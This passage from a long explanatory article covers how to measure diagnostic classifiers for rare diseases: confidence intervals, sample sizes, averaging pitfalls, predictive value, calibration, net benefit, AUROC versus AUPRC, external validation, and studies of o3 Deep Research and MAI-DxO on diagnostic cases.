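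Choosing the threshold is difficult with so few patients. One method, from conformal prediction, sets it at the lowest score that any of *n* known patients received from a model that had not trained on them. A new patient from the same population then scores above it with a probability of about *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 94% with 16 patients and 80% with four, so four patients are too few to guarantee 90%. The method can also send many people to a doctor. For the classifier in the table, a threshold at the lowest of 16 scores would typically refer about 600 of the 1,000 people.

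### General-purpose models on unsolved genetic cases

Large language models don't need a training set for each disease, because they have learned from medical text and can search the literature while working on a case. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the largest recent test on real patients with rare diseases. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tested the reasoning model o3 Deep Research on 376 cases that specialists had analysed without finding a diagnosis.

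Each case consisted of standardised terms for the patient's symptoms, details such as age, and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and justify it. At least two people reviewed each candidate. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only after experts had classified the variant as disease-causing, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had told the family.

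| Group | Yield | Confirmed diagnoses | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 13.3% | 2 | 15 |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10.0% | 10 | 100 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 6.6% | 4 | 61 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 1.0% | 2 | 200 |
| All four groups | 4.8% | 18 | 376 |

The two early-psychosis diagnoses are compatible with a true yield between about 2% and 40%. One of them shows how the model differs from an ordinary classifier. The child's illness was caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22 that the variant table did not list. The model inferred the defect from a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome and the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and a new genome sequence confirmed it. Another patient, Kyra, learned the cause of her muscle disease shortly before turning 28, after nearly 20 years of tests. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients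 get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a charity's figure of only 60 published cases of her condition, myofibrillar myopathy, so no hospital could train a classifier for it.

Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, already made elsewhere but missing from the record the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. The rediscoveries are still useful evidence, because the model reached the right diagnosis even though it was not in the record.

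The study can't show how much of the yield is due to the model, because no second team reanalysed the same cases without it. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains. The researchers did not measure the workload from wrong suggestions or how long the experts spent on review, although ABC News reports a figure of six to ten minutes per case from them. If the model proposed a cause in every case, the reviewers rejected about 20 proposals for each diagnosis they confirmed. The ABC News article also describes the project as a review of 18 patients' data, which leaves out the 358 cases that stayed unsolved.

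Tests on solved cases give a rough idea of sensitivity. The team ran the model twice on each case. It named the correct gene and variant both times for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, and the correct diagnosis both times for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used the same cases to refine its instructions to the model. The model's confidence scores averaged 85.6 out of 100 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. The scores helped reviewers decide where to look first, but they weren't calibrated probabilities, and seeing them may have influenced the reviewers' judgement. The study did not test o3's successors.

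### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The second test, published in *Science* in October 2026, used simulated patients. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors. In the 2025 version, one role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the work.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test of diagnosis. The system being tested, or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A second language model has the full report and reveals findings only on request, inventing a plausible result if the report doesn't mention a requested test. A third model judges whether the final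 diagnosis is close enough to the correct one that treatment would be largely the same. Doctors who graded 112 of the same diagnoses disagreed with the third model on five.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. In the 2025 version, the doctors could not look anything up and averaged 20%, so the ban on references had made the gap look wider. The comparison with generalists still favours the system, since a real hospital would send such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether an AI system with such broad knowledge should be compared with single doctors or whole hospital teams.

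The cases are a poor sample of ordinary patients because journals publish them for being difficult and instructive. None of the 304 patients turned out to be healthy, so the test couldn't measure false positives, which matter a great deal for rare diseases. Suppose 5 in 10,000 patients have a disease, and a system finds all five but also wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of the others. About 100 people would get a false diagnosis, and only one in 21 positive results would be correct.

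The *Science* study added a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. The cases came from a major database of emergency admissions, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). This result makes it much less likely that the system is good only at puzzles. But both scores are averages over many diseases, from Covid-19 pneumonia to a hormone-producing tumour in a newborn, so they don't give the sensitivity for any one disease. Microsoft next plans to have real patients use the system at a Boston hospital, where researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones.

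For a developer with 20 patients, a general-purpose model is at least an easy alternative to the classifier. It needs no training on those patients, so all 20 can be used to test it, along with a few hundred people who don't have the disease. If any of the 20 appear in published case reports, the model may get the diagnosis right only because the report was in its training data. Nori and colleagues tested for this by holding back their 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. Their system did about as well on those as on the rest.

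## Measuring performance disease by disease, with its uncertainty

Testing on all 20 patients with the rare disease is much better than testing on four, but chance can still affect the result a lot. If a classifier finds 18 of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity among all patients with the disease could plausibly be between 70% and 97% (the 95% confidence interval). If researchers repeated the test many times on new patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

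### One sensitivity per disease

The natural starting point is the confusion table, with one sensitivity for each row and an interval beside it. For shares like these, the Wilson interval works well even with very few patients:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of patients with the disease in the test, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the invented test set, the classifier found one of four patients with the rare disease. With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 4, the interval is centred at 37% and extends 33 points either way, from 5% to 70%.

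| Patients found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 176 of 180 (healthy) | 97.8% | 94% to 99% |
| 12 of 16 (commoner disease) | 75.0% | 51% to 90% |
| 1 of 4 (rare disease) | 25.0% | 5% to 70% |
| 9 of 10 | 90.0% | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90.0% | 83% to 94% |

The simplest textbook formula, the Wald interval, is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the classifier finds one of four patients, this gives −17% to 67%, although sensitivity cannot be negative. If it finds all four, the Wald interval is 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 51% to 100%.

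Cross-validation narrows the interval by testing every patient. If the invented classifier found five of the 20 patients with the rare disease, the sensitivity would still be 25%, but the interval would shrink to between 11% and 47%. This interval is a little too narrow, since the five models behind the predictions share most of their training patients.

### How many patients the test needs

Developers can turn the calculation around and ask how many patients they need for a given precision. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, they need

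*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 139 patients with the disease.

Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 139 cases. If 2% of patients have the disease, a team would have to test nearly 7,000 consecutive patients to expect that many. Because the number of cases varies by chance, a team that wants a nine-in-ten chance of reaching 139 would need to plan for about 7,750. A sensitivity near 75% takes 289 cases for the same margin. Widening the margin to ten points around 90% reduces the requirement to 35 cases, or about 1,750 consecutive patients.

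The cheaper option is to collect known cases, for example from a disease registry, and add a few hundred people without the disease. This gives a fair estimate of sensitivity if the known cases resemble those the classifier will be used on. They may not if the registry contains mostly severe cases.

For a full evaluation that includes the predicted probabilities, Van Calster and colleagues cite earlier advice to have at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. They add that newer formulas give more specific sample sizes.

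All of these counts refer to patients. Twenty images of one person's retina contain much less information than images of 20 people, so an interval that treats the 20 images as independent is too narrow. The usual way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the old one at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this a thousand times or more to see how much the score varies. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* compared drawing individual frames from videos of operations with drawing whole operations first and then frames within them. For recognising surgical actions in 3,946 frames from 45 operations, the second method gave intervals 7 to 13 times as wide. For outlining instruments in frames from ten operations, they were about twice as wide. The effect will be much smaller in a dataset with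 two scans per patient, but the bootstrap should still draw patients rather than images.

### When the intervals themselves go wrong

A 95% confidence interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time, particularly with few patients. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked this on 12 image classification tasks with 19 trained models, and on 12 tasks that involve outlining structures in images. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets of various sizes from it, calculated an interval for each, and counted how many intervals contained the true score.

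A reliable and precise result required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task, the measure and the type of interval. The Wilson interval was the best for accuracy, and its advantage over the bootstrap mattered with 25 cases or fewer. With ten cases, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the ordinary (percentile) bootstrap, but it was about 50 percentage points wide and so of little practical use. An interval ten points wide typically required about 250 cases.

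Scores averaged over classes needed more cases than pooled scores. The bootstrap interval for accuracy reached 94% reliability with about 50 cases, while the interval for balanced accuracy needed three times as many. Narrowing the balanced accuracy interval to a width of five points took about 1,000 cases, and 1,000 cases were not enough to do the same for AUROC.

For example, the invented classifier has a balanced accuracy of 65.9%, with a margin of about 16 points either way, and an accuracy of 94.5%, with a margin of about three. Roughly 80% of the uncertainty in the balanced accuracy comes from the four patients with the rare disease, because the sensitivity for that disease counts for a third of the average.

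Uneven classes also caused most of the worst bootstrap intervals. In André and colleagues' results for test sets of 50 cases, all of the worst intervals for accuracy came from imbalanced datasets, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. Their tasks had at most six classes, so the problem is likely to be worse in a dataset with dozens of rare diseases.

The bootstrap has two weaknesses with a rare class. If only four of 200 test patients have the rare disease, nearly 2% of the redrawn test sets will contain none of them, leaving the sensitivity undefined. Drawing patients separately within each class avoids this. The second weakness is that if the classifier found all four, every redrawn test set gives a sensitivity of 100%, so the bootstrap interval, like the Wald interval, wrongly shows no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is simpler and better for a single disease's sensitivity, but the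 bootstrap is still useful for balanced accuracy and other measures that have no such formula.

### Whether a new classifier is really better

Most papers on diagnostic classifiers compare a new model with older ones, and the differences tend to be small. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 126 classification papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The median test set had 500 images, and the median lead of the best method over the runner-up was one percentage point. They estimated the probability that the best method was not actually better than the runner-up. It was above 5% for 86% of the papers and above 30% for 58%. Only 13% of the papers included a significance test.

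Suppose one classifier gets 91% of 500 images right and another gets 90%, a difference of five images. How strongly this favors the first classifier depends on how often the two disagree. If the first is right and the second wrong on 40 images, and the reverse happens on 35, the probability that the first is no better is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, it falls to about 5%. This fits the finding by Christodoulou and colleagues that showing a one-point gain requires a test set at least eight times the median size.

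The papers did not report how often the models agreed, so the team estimated this from other datasets. The conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values. If a claim has a 30% probability of being false, the new method is still more likely than not to be better. But the estimates leave out overfitting to the test set and selective publication, both of which would make false claims more likely.

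Sensitivity estimates are even less certain for a rare disease. If 2% of the images in a 500-image test set show the disease, there are only ten such images, and each one changes the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. Comparisons between classifiers are uncertain too. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 20 patients with the disease, and one detects 14 while the other detects 11. They disagree on seven patients, five detected only by the first classifier and two only by the second. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

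### Averages that hide a disease

A classifier for several diseases has one sensitivity per class, and authors usually combine them. Pooling (or micro-averaging) adds up the correct and wrong answers over all classes before calculating a score, so every patient counts equally. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each class and then takes the plain average, so every class counts equally. Pooled sensitivity equals accuracy, and macro-averaged sensitivity is balanced accuracy. Some papers also give a "weighted" average, which weights each class by its number of patients and, for sensitivity, also equals accuracy.

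One version of pooling makes the classifier look even better. It treats the three classes as three yes-or-no questions about each patient, which makes 600 answers for the 200 test patients. Each misdiagnosed patient produces two wrong answers (a missed class and a falsely named one) and one right answer. The classifier misdiagnoses 11 patients, so it gets 578 of the 600 answers right, or 96.3%. With more classes, the figure rises further, because each disease that the classifier correctly doesn't name counts as a right answer.

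The table below shows how several measures change if the invented classifier classifies its one correctly diagnosed rare-disease patient as healthy, so that it misses every case of the disease. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between true and predicted classes.

| Measure | Finds 1 of 4 | Finds 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Pooled yes-or-no answers | 96.3% | 96.0% |
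| MCC | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.9% | 57.6% |
| Sensitivity for the rare disease | 25% | 0% |

The macro averages change much more, but they don't show which disease is responsible. Each disease also has less effect on the average as the number of diseases grows. In a classifier for 30 diseases, sensitivity for one disease could drop from 100% to zero and balanced accuracy would fall by only 3.3 percentage points. A macro average therefore can't replace the list of sensitivities.

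### Predictive value depends on who is tested

A doctor with a positive result in hand wants to know how likely it is that the patient has the disease. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, sensitivity starts from the true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, while the positive predictive value starts from the result. The two are linked by the prevalence:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

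For a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the results per 1,000 patients are:

| Prevalence | Correct positives | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

Every row describes the same classifier. At a prevalence of 20%, which is realistic for a specialist clinic, about four in five positive results are correct. In general practice, where perhaps 1% of patients have the disease, about six in seven positive results are wrong. If the developers used a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, they would measure a positive predictive value of 95%, which applies to neither setting.

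Developers can estimate a classifier's positive predictive value in a particular clinic from its measured sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of the disease there. The result depends heavily on the specificity, which is usually easy to measure because healthy people are plentiful. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a predictive value of 15%. Raising the specificity to 99% increases that to 48%, while raising the sensitivity to 100% instead increases it only to 17%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new clinic, but they often don't, since milder cases are harder to detect.

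### Checking the probabilities

A calibration plot shows whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match how often patients have the disease. The usual way to draw one is to sort the test patients by predicted probability, divide them into ten equal groups, and plot the share who have the disease in each group against the group's average prediction. For a well-calibrated model, the points fall along the diagonal. A smoothed curve avoids the arbitrary cuts between groups, and Van Calster and colleagues prefer it.

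The O:E ratio and the calibration slope help in interpreting the plot. The O:E ratio is the number of patients who have the disease divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, it was 1.23, with a confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.29. There were 434 malignant tumours among the 894 women, and about 353 were expected. The calibration slope was 0.93, so the probabilities had about the right spread but were too low across the range.

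Machine-learning papers favour a single measure of calibration, the expected calibration error. Van Calster and colleagues object that it depends on how researchers group the predictions and doesn't show whether risks are too high or too low. A more serious problem for rare diseases is that an uninformative model can score well. If prevalence is 2%, a model that gives everybody a 2% probability has an error of zero, although it doesn't distinguish between patients. A model that gives everybody a probability of zero has an error of only 0.02.

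Estimating calibration also takes many cases. If the expected number is 20 and 20 patients have the disease, the O:E ratio is a perfect 1.0, but its interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55. With 100 cases the interval is 0.82 to 1.22, and with 200 it is 0.87 to 1.15. If a calibration plot divides 1,000 patients, 20 of them cases, into ten groups, most groups will contain one case or none. Data this sparse can support little more than the O:E ratio and a plot with three or four groups. A classifier of several diseases needs a separate plot for each, because good calibration for "healthy" can hide poor calibration for everything else. Checking calibration matters most after training on artificially balanced data, which tends to inflate the predicted probabilities.

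When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities became more accurate, and the measures of how accurate the probabilities are improved. At the 10% threshold, though, accuracy, F1 and most of the other summary scores became markedly worse. Recalibration had raised the risk estimates, so more women crossed the threshold, which increased sensitivity and reduced specificity. That is a sensible trade when a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation, but accuracy and F1 don't reflect that weighting. Someone who chose between the two versions by F1 would have kept the one with the less accurate probabilities.

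### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the relative harm of the two kinds of error into the score itself. It counts the patients correctly treated and subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by how much harm it does compared with the good of finding a case:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients tested and *t* is the decision threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the weight on false alarms is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. ADNEX found 414 cancers and raised 164 false alarms among 894 women, so its net benefit is 0.463 − 0.183/9 = 0.44. To be useful at this threshold, ADNEX must have a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating nobody, neither of which needs a classifier.

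Giving none of the 894 women the extensive operation has a net benefit of zero. Giving it to all of them would find all 434 cancers but give 460 women a needless operation, for a net benefit of 0.43. The model's net benefit is only slightly higher. Compared with operating on everyone, the model spares 33 women in every 100 a needless extensive operation but misses about 2.2 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as nine needless operations, the model's advantage is equivalent to about 13 fewer needless operations per 100 women.

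Researchers usually plot net benefit as a decision curve, which covers the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple policies throughout its range of 5% to 40%.

A classifier has a higher net benefit than treating nobody exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and a higher net benefit than treating everybody exactly when the share of sick people among its negatives is below the threshold. The classifier in the prevalence table, with a positive predictive value of 15% at 1% prevalence, is worth using if doctors would accept nine false alarms per case found (a threshold of 10%). If they would accept only four (a threshold of 20%), using it does more harm than ignoring it, despite its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%.

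Like the other measures, net benefit is unreliable when there are few cases. Suppose doctors would accept nine false alarms to find one case of the invented rare disease. The classifier found one case and raised two false alarms among 200 people, for a net benefit of 0.0039. If it had missed that case, the net benefit would have been −0.0011, which is worse than doing nothing. Van Calster and colleagues note that statisticians still debate whether net benefit should have a confidence interval at all, but four cases are too few to base a decision on whether it is positive or negative.

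### AUROC against AUPRC

Researchers also want a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, but they disagree about which one to use. Many consider AUROC misleading when a disease is rare and use AUPRC instead. This argument goes back at least to a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced data, repeats it, arguing that the abundant normal cases can dominate AUROC. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) chose its final classifier by AUPRC because many abnormalities in scans are rare.

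A classifier can have a high AUROC for a rare disease and still raise many false alarms for each case it finds. Suppose its AUROC is 0.98 for a disease that one person in 1,000 has. If its scores follow bell curves, it can find 90% of the cases while wrongly flagging about 5% of healthy people, which is about 58 false alarms for every case found.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that class imbalance doesn't make AUPRC the better measure. They proved that the two differ mainly in which errors they penalise most. Both can be written as an average over the patients with the disease. For each such patient, AUROC uses the share of healthy people who score higher, while AUPRC uses the share of healthy people among everyone who scores at least as high. A few false alarms at the top of the list therefore lower AUPRC substantially.

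Suppose 100 people include two with the disease, and the classifier ranks them 2nd and 50th. The AUROC is 0.750 and the AUPRC is 0.27. Now the developers can correct one mistake by swapping a sick person with the healthy person just above:

| Ranks of the two patients | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 50th | 0.750 | 0.270 |
| 1st and 50th | 0.755 | 0.520 |
| 2nd and 49th | 0.755 | 0.270 |

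AUROC rises by the same amount for either correction. AUPRC nearly doubles for the one at the top of the ranking and hardly changes for the one in the middle. If the hospital can investigate only one or two people, the correction at the top is the valuable one. If it is screening for cancer and must not miss anybody, the correction for the patient in 50th place matters more, even though it barely raises AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC for picking a few candidates for an expensive follow-up when false alarms are the main concern, and AUROC for screening or for comparing models with no particular use in mind.

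They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which the disease is more common. They simulated two groups of equal size with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made the small change to the ranking that most improved the overall score. Optimizing AUROC improved both groups about equally, but optimizing AUPRC improved the 5% group far more and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, worsened the ranking in the 1% group. On four public datasets, only one of them medical, the effect was mild and inconsistent where the groups had similar prevalences, and it grew as the prevalences diverged. Their mathematical proof of the bias assumes perfect calibration in the group with the lower prevalence. The bias is plausible for hospital data, but its size there is uncertain.

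To find out how the preference for the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) had spread, researchers searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 gave no source, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The paper most often misread recommends looking at the whole precision–recall curve, which is different from ranking models by AUPRC.

Van Calster and colleagues prefer AUROC. They do not consider it misleading, since it measures how well a model separates sick from healthy people and was never meant to count false alarms. They reject AUPRC for medical use because it has no clear interpretation, changes with prevalence and does not directly account for healthy people correctly classified as healthy. The argument has changed some practice. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) used AUROC and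 cited McDermott and colleagues as the reason.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is no reason to select models by AUPRC. Their critics are also right that an AUROC of 0.98 gives readers a false impression of how a classifier will perform on a rare disease, but reporting the positive predictive value at the intended threshold addresses this directly, in terms doctors can use. AUPRC can still be worth reporting for a classifier that will produce a short list of patients. It should appear with the prevalence and should not be compared between datasets with different prevalences.

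With few cases, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC matters less than the noise in both. An AUROC of 0.86 measured on four patients with the disease and 196 without has a margin of error of about 0.23 either way. With 100 patients with the disease and 4,900 without, the margin is about 0.05. For AUPRC averaged over classes, André and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap confidence interval was unusually slow to become reliable as the sample grew.

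### Whether to report measures that change with prevalence

The use of accuracy, positive predictive value and F1, which all change with the mix of patients, is also disputed. The checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, agreed by a panel of 92 experts, rejects all three when classes are substantially imbalanced and recommends balanced accuracy, sensitivity and AUROC instead.

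This is good advice for comparing classifiers across datasets, where a difference in predictive value may reflect only a difference in prevalence. But following it literally would leave out predictive value, the number doctors most need. In the prevalence table, the classifier's balanced accuracy is 92.5% in every row, while the share of its positive results that are wrong rises from 18% to 85%.

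The same checklist suggests stating, where appropriate, the prevalence expected in practice and the resulting numbers of false positives and false negatives at clinically relevant thresholds. Readers can calculate the predictive value from those numbers, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Van Calster and colleagues accept predictive values as descriptive measures, provided that the negative predictive value is reported too and that neither replaces AUROC, calibration and net benefit. It is sensible to judge predictive values by whether they were calculated at the clinic's own prevalence. If the test patients were consecutive arrivals at that clinic, a predictive value of 15% is correct and important, however imbalanced the classes.

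F1 is harder to defend. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues examined, only F1 failed both of their tests. It can be higher for a model with wrong probabilities than for one with correct probabilities, and it mixes statistical performance with the harm of errors without making that harm explicit. Its value depends on which class the researcher calls positive. For ADNEX, it is 0.82 if "malignant" is the positive class and 0.76 if "benign" is. F1 also loses its meaning in *VAE-Inf*, which flagged as many cases in each dataset as there were in the rare class. Sensitivity, positive predictive value and F1 are then always equal, and the threshold does not depend on the harm of an error.

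### Choosing the measures

*Metrics reloaded* offers the most systematic procedure for making the choice. The 73 experts in the consortium settled it through five workshops and nine surveys, and it therefore represents a consensus and not an experimental result. The user first describes the problem in a standard form, including how uneven the classes are, whether some confusions are worse than others, and whether the classes in the test set are as common as in the target population. For classifying whole images, the procedure then has four steps:

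1. Choose one measure for all classes together. If some confusions do more harm than others, this is expected cost. Otherwise it is accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC, depending on the prevalences.
2. Add a measure for each class, comparing it with all the others.
3. Add a measure that covers all thresholds, again for each class. AUROC is the default, and average precision (AUPRC) is an alternative for uneven classes. (The preprint has "high class balance" here, evidently a slip for imbalance.)
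4. Add a calibration measure if anyone will use the probabilities.

The procedure's second step is optional, but the third is always recommended, because a single score for all classes can hide failure on one of them.

Expected cost is less familiar than the other measures but suits rare diseases well. Doctors first assign a weight to each kind of mistake. Suppose that for the invented classifier they give a weight of 1 to a false alarm in a healthy person, 5 to a missed case of the more common disease, 5 to a confusion between the two diseases, and 20 to a rare-disease patient sent home as healthy. The four false alarms then add 4, the three missed common cases 15, the two confusions 10 and the two missed rare cases 40. The total is 69, or 0.35 per patient. Calling everyone healthy would give 160, or 0.80 per patient. The classifier more than halves that total, and the two missed rare cases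 account for over half of what remains. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the calculation is worth repeating with other plausible values.

*Metrics reloaded* and Van Calster and colleagues differ mainly over the second step, where *Metrics reloaded* suggests the F-score family. Five people, including Van Calster, worked on both papers, so the difference reflects changing advice more than a disagreement between two camps. For a diagnosis that leads to a decision, sensitivity and specificity for each disease at a stated threshold, plus the predictive values at the clinic's prevalence, give a doctor all the information F1 would and more. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions within an image, where nobody can count the true negatives.

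When a disease has fewer than about ten patients in the test set, most of these measures are too unstable to interpret. The counts and their Wilson interval are still worth reporting ("found one of four, with two false alarms among 196 people"), along with a short description of each missed patient. Knowing that all three missed patients had an early form of the disease is more useful to a developer than an AUROC with a margin of error of 0.23.

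## Testing on other hospitals' patients and in use

A confidence interval reflects chance variation among patients like those in the test set, not the change in performance when a classifier moves to a clinic with different patients, scanners and practices. External validation on patients from elsewhere can measure that change, but a test set taken from the development data can't. Scores are usually lower in external validation, and for a rare class there are often too few new patients to tell by how much.

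### What changes between the data and the clinic

Disease prevalence nearly always differs between hospitals, and a classifier's positive predictive value changes with it. Hospitals also code diagnoses differently, so a classifier can seem to fail at a new hospital only because staff there record the disease less often.

A classifier's sensitivity can depend on what proportion of the cases are severe. For example, one that finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones would have a sensitivity of 88% at a specialist hospital where 80% of cases are severe, but 67% among a family doctor's patients, where 20% are severe. Developers who record severity can measure sensitivity separately for severe and mild cases and calculate it for any mix. But 20 cases from the specialist hospital would include only about four mild ones, too few to estimate sensitivity to mild disease reliably.

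New equipment tends to shift everyone's scores together. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy people. If a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation, specificity drops to 87%, which means 126 false alarms per 1,000 healthy people instead of 50. If it lowers every score by the same amount, sensitivity drops to 78%. The AUROC stays at 0.98 either way, because the ranking doesn't change. A hospital can correct this without any new cases of the disease by moving the threshold until 5% of healthy people are flagged again. The correction fails if the scanner affects the scores of sick and healthy people differently.

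Sometimes a classifier no longer ranks sick patients above healthy ones when it is tested on outside data. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested programs that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings. Two simpler models had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 in cross-validation. On one outside dataset they found none of the murmurs, and on another their AUROCs were 0.31 and 0.32. Guessing would have scored 0.5, so they had presumably learned a pattern that was reversed in the new recordings. Nine deep networks scored between about 0.82 and 0.90 on the original data, but the thresholds that had worked on that data gave lopsided results on other datasets.

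### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test holds back the hospital's most recent patients. Developers might train on records from 2015 to 2023 and test on those from 2024 and 2025. This exposes changes in coding, treatment and equipment over time, but not a quirk that stays the same, such as one caused by a scanner the hospital has kept. It also yields few rare cases, since a hospital that saw 20 patients with a rare disease in ten years will see about four in two years.

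Testing a classifier on patients from another hospital exposes those local quirks. But developers need about 200 patients with the disease at each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. With 20 at each, the difference between finding 18 cases at the first and 16 at the second could easily be due to chance.

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on live patients but staff don't see its output. Developers learn whether a blood result that appears in old records arrives before the prediction is made, and how many alarms staff would get in a week. Nobody acts on the output, so it can't influence who gets the definitive test. For a rare disease, a silent trial estimates the false alarm rate much more precisely than the sensitivity. If 5 in 10,000 patients have the disease, a trial of 10,000 patients will include about five cases. Even if the classifier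 finds all five, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 57% to 100%. If it flags 100 of the other 9,995 patients, the false alarm rate is 1.0%, with an interval from 0.8% to 1.2%.

To show whether patients do better, a trial must have staff use the classifier's output, and it must assign patients at random to show whether the classifier is the reason. Such a trial has to be very large when the outcome is rare. Gommers and colleagues published the final results of a Swedish breast screening trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software scored the images and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores.

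| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Cancers that surface between screenings matter most to the women screened, because they include fast-growing cancers and those that radiologists missed. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was 11 cancers and could be due to chance. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. This trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse, which requires far fewer women.

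The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Some of the surplus is probably luck, and some is probably tumours that would otherwise have appeared at a later screening, or never. The trial is still much stronger evidence than any comparison on stored images. But even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare classes, because a type of tumour making up 5% of the cancers would have only about 20 cases in each group.

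### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

Most published models are never tested on patients from another hospital. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review of 61 studies, found two that included such a test. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care, and 84 (14.7%) included one. The share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

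Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports on a Johns Hopkins review of 86 image-reading algorithms. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six recent studies of CT and MRI that met its criteria. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled studies of bone fractures.

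| Review | What it compared | Result on outside patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | 82 intensive care models with an AUROC | 0.037 lower on average; more than 0.05 lower in 49.5% |
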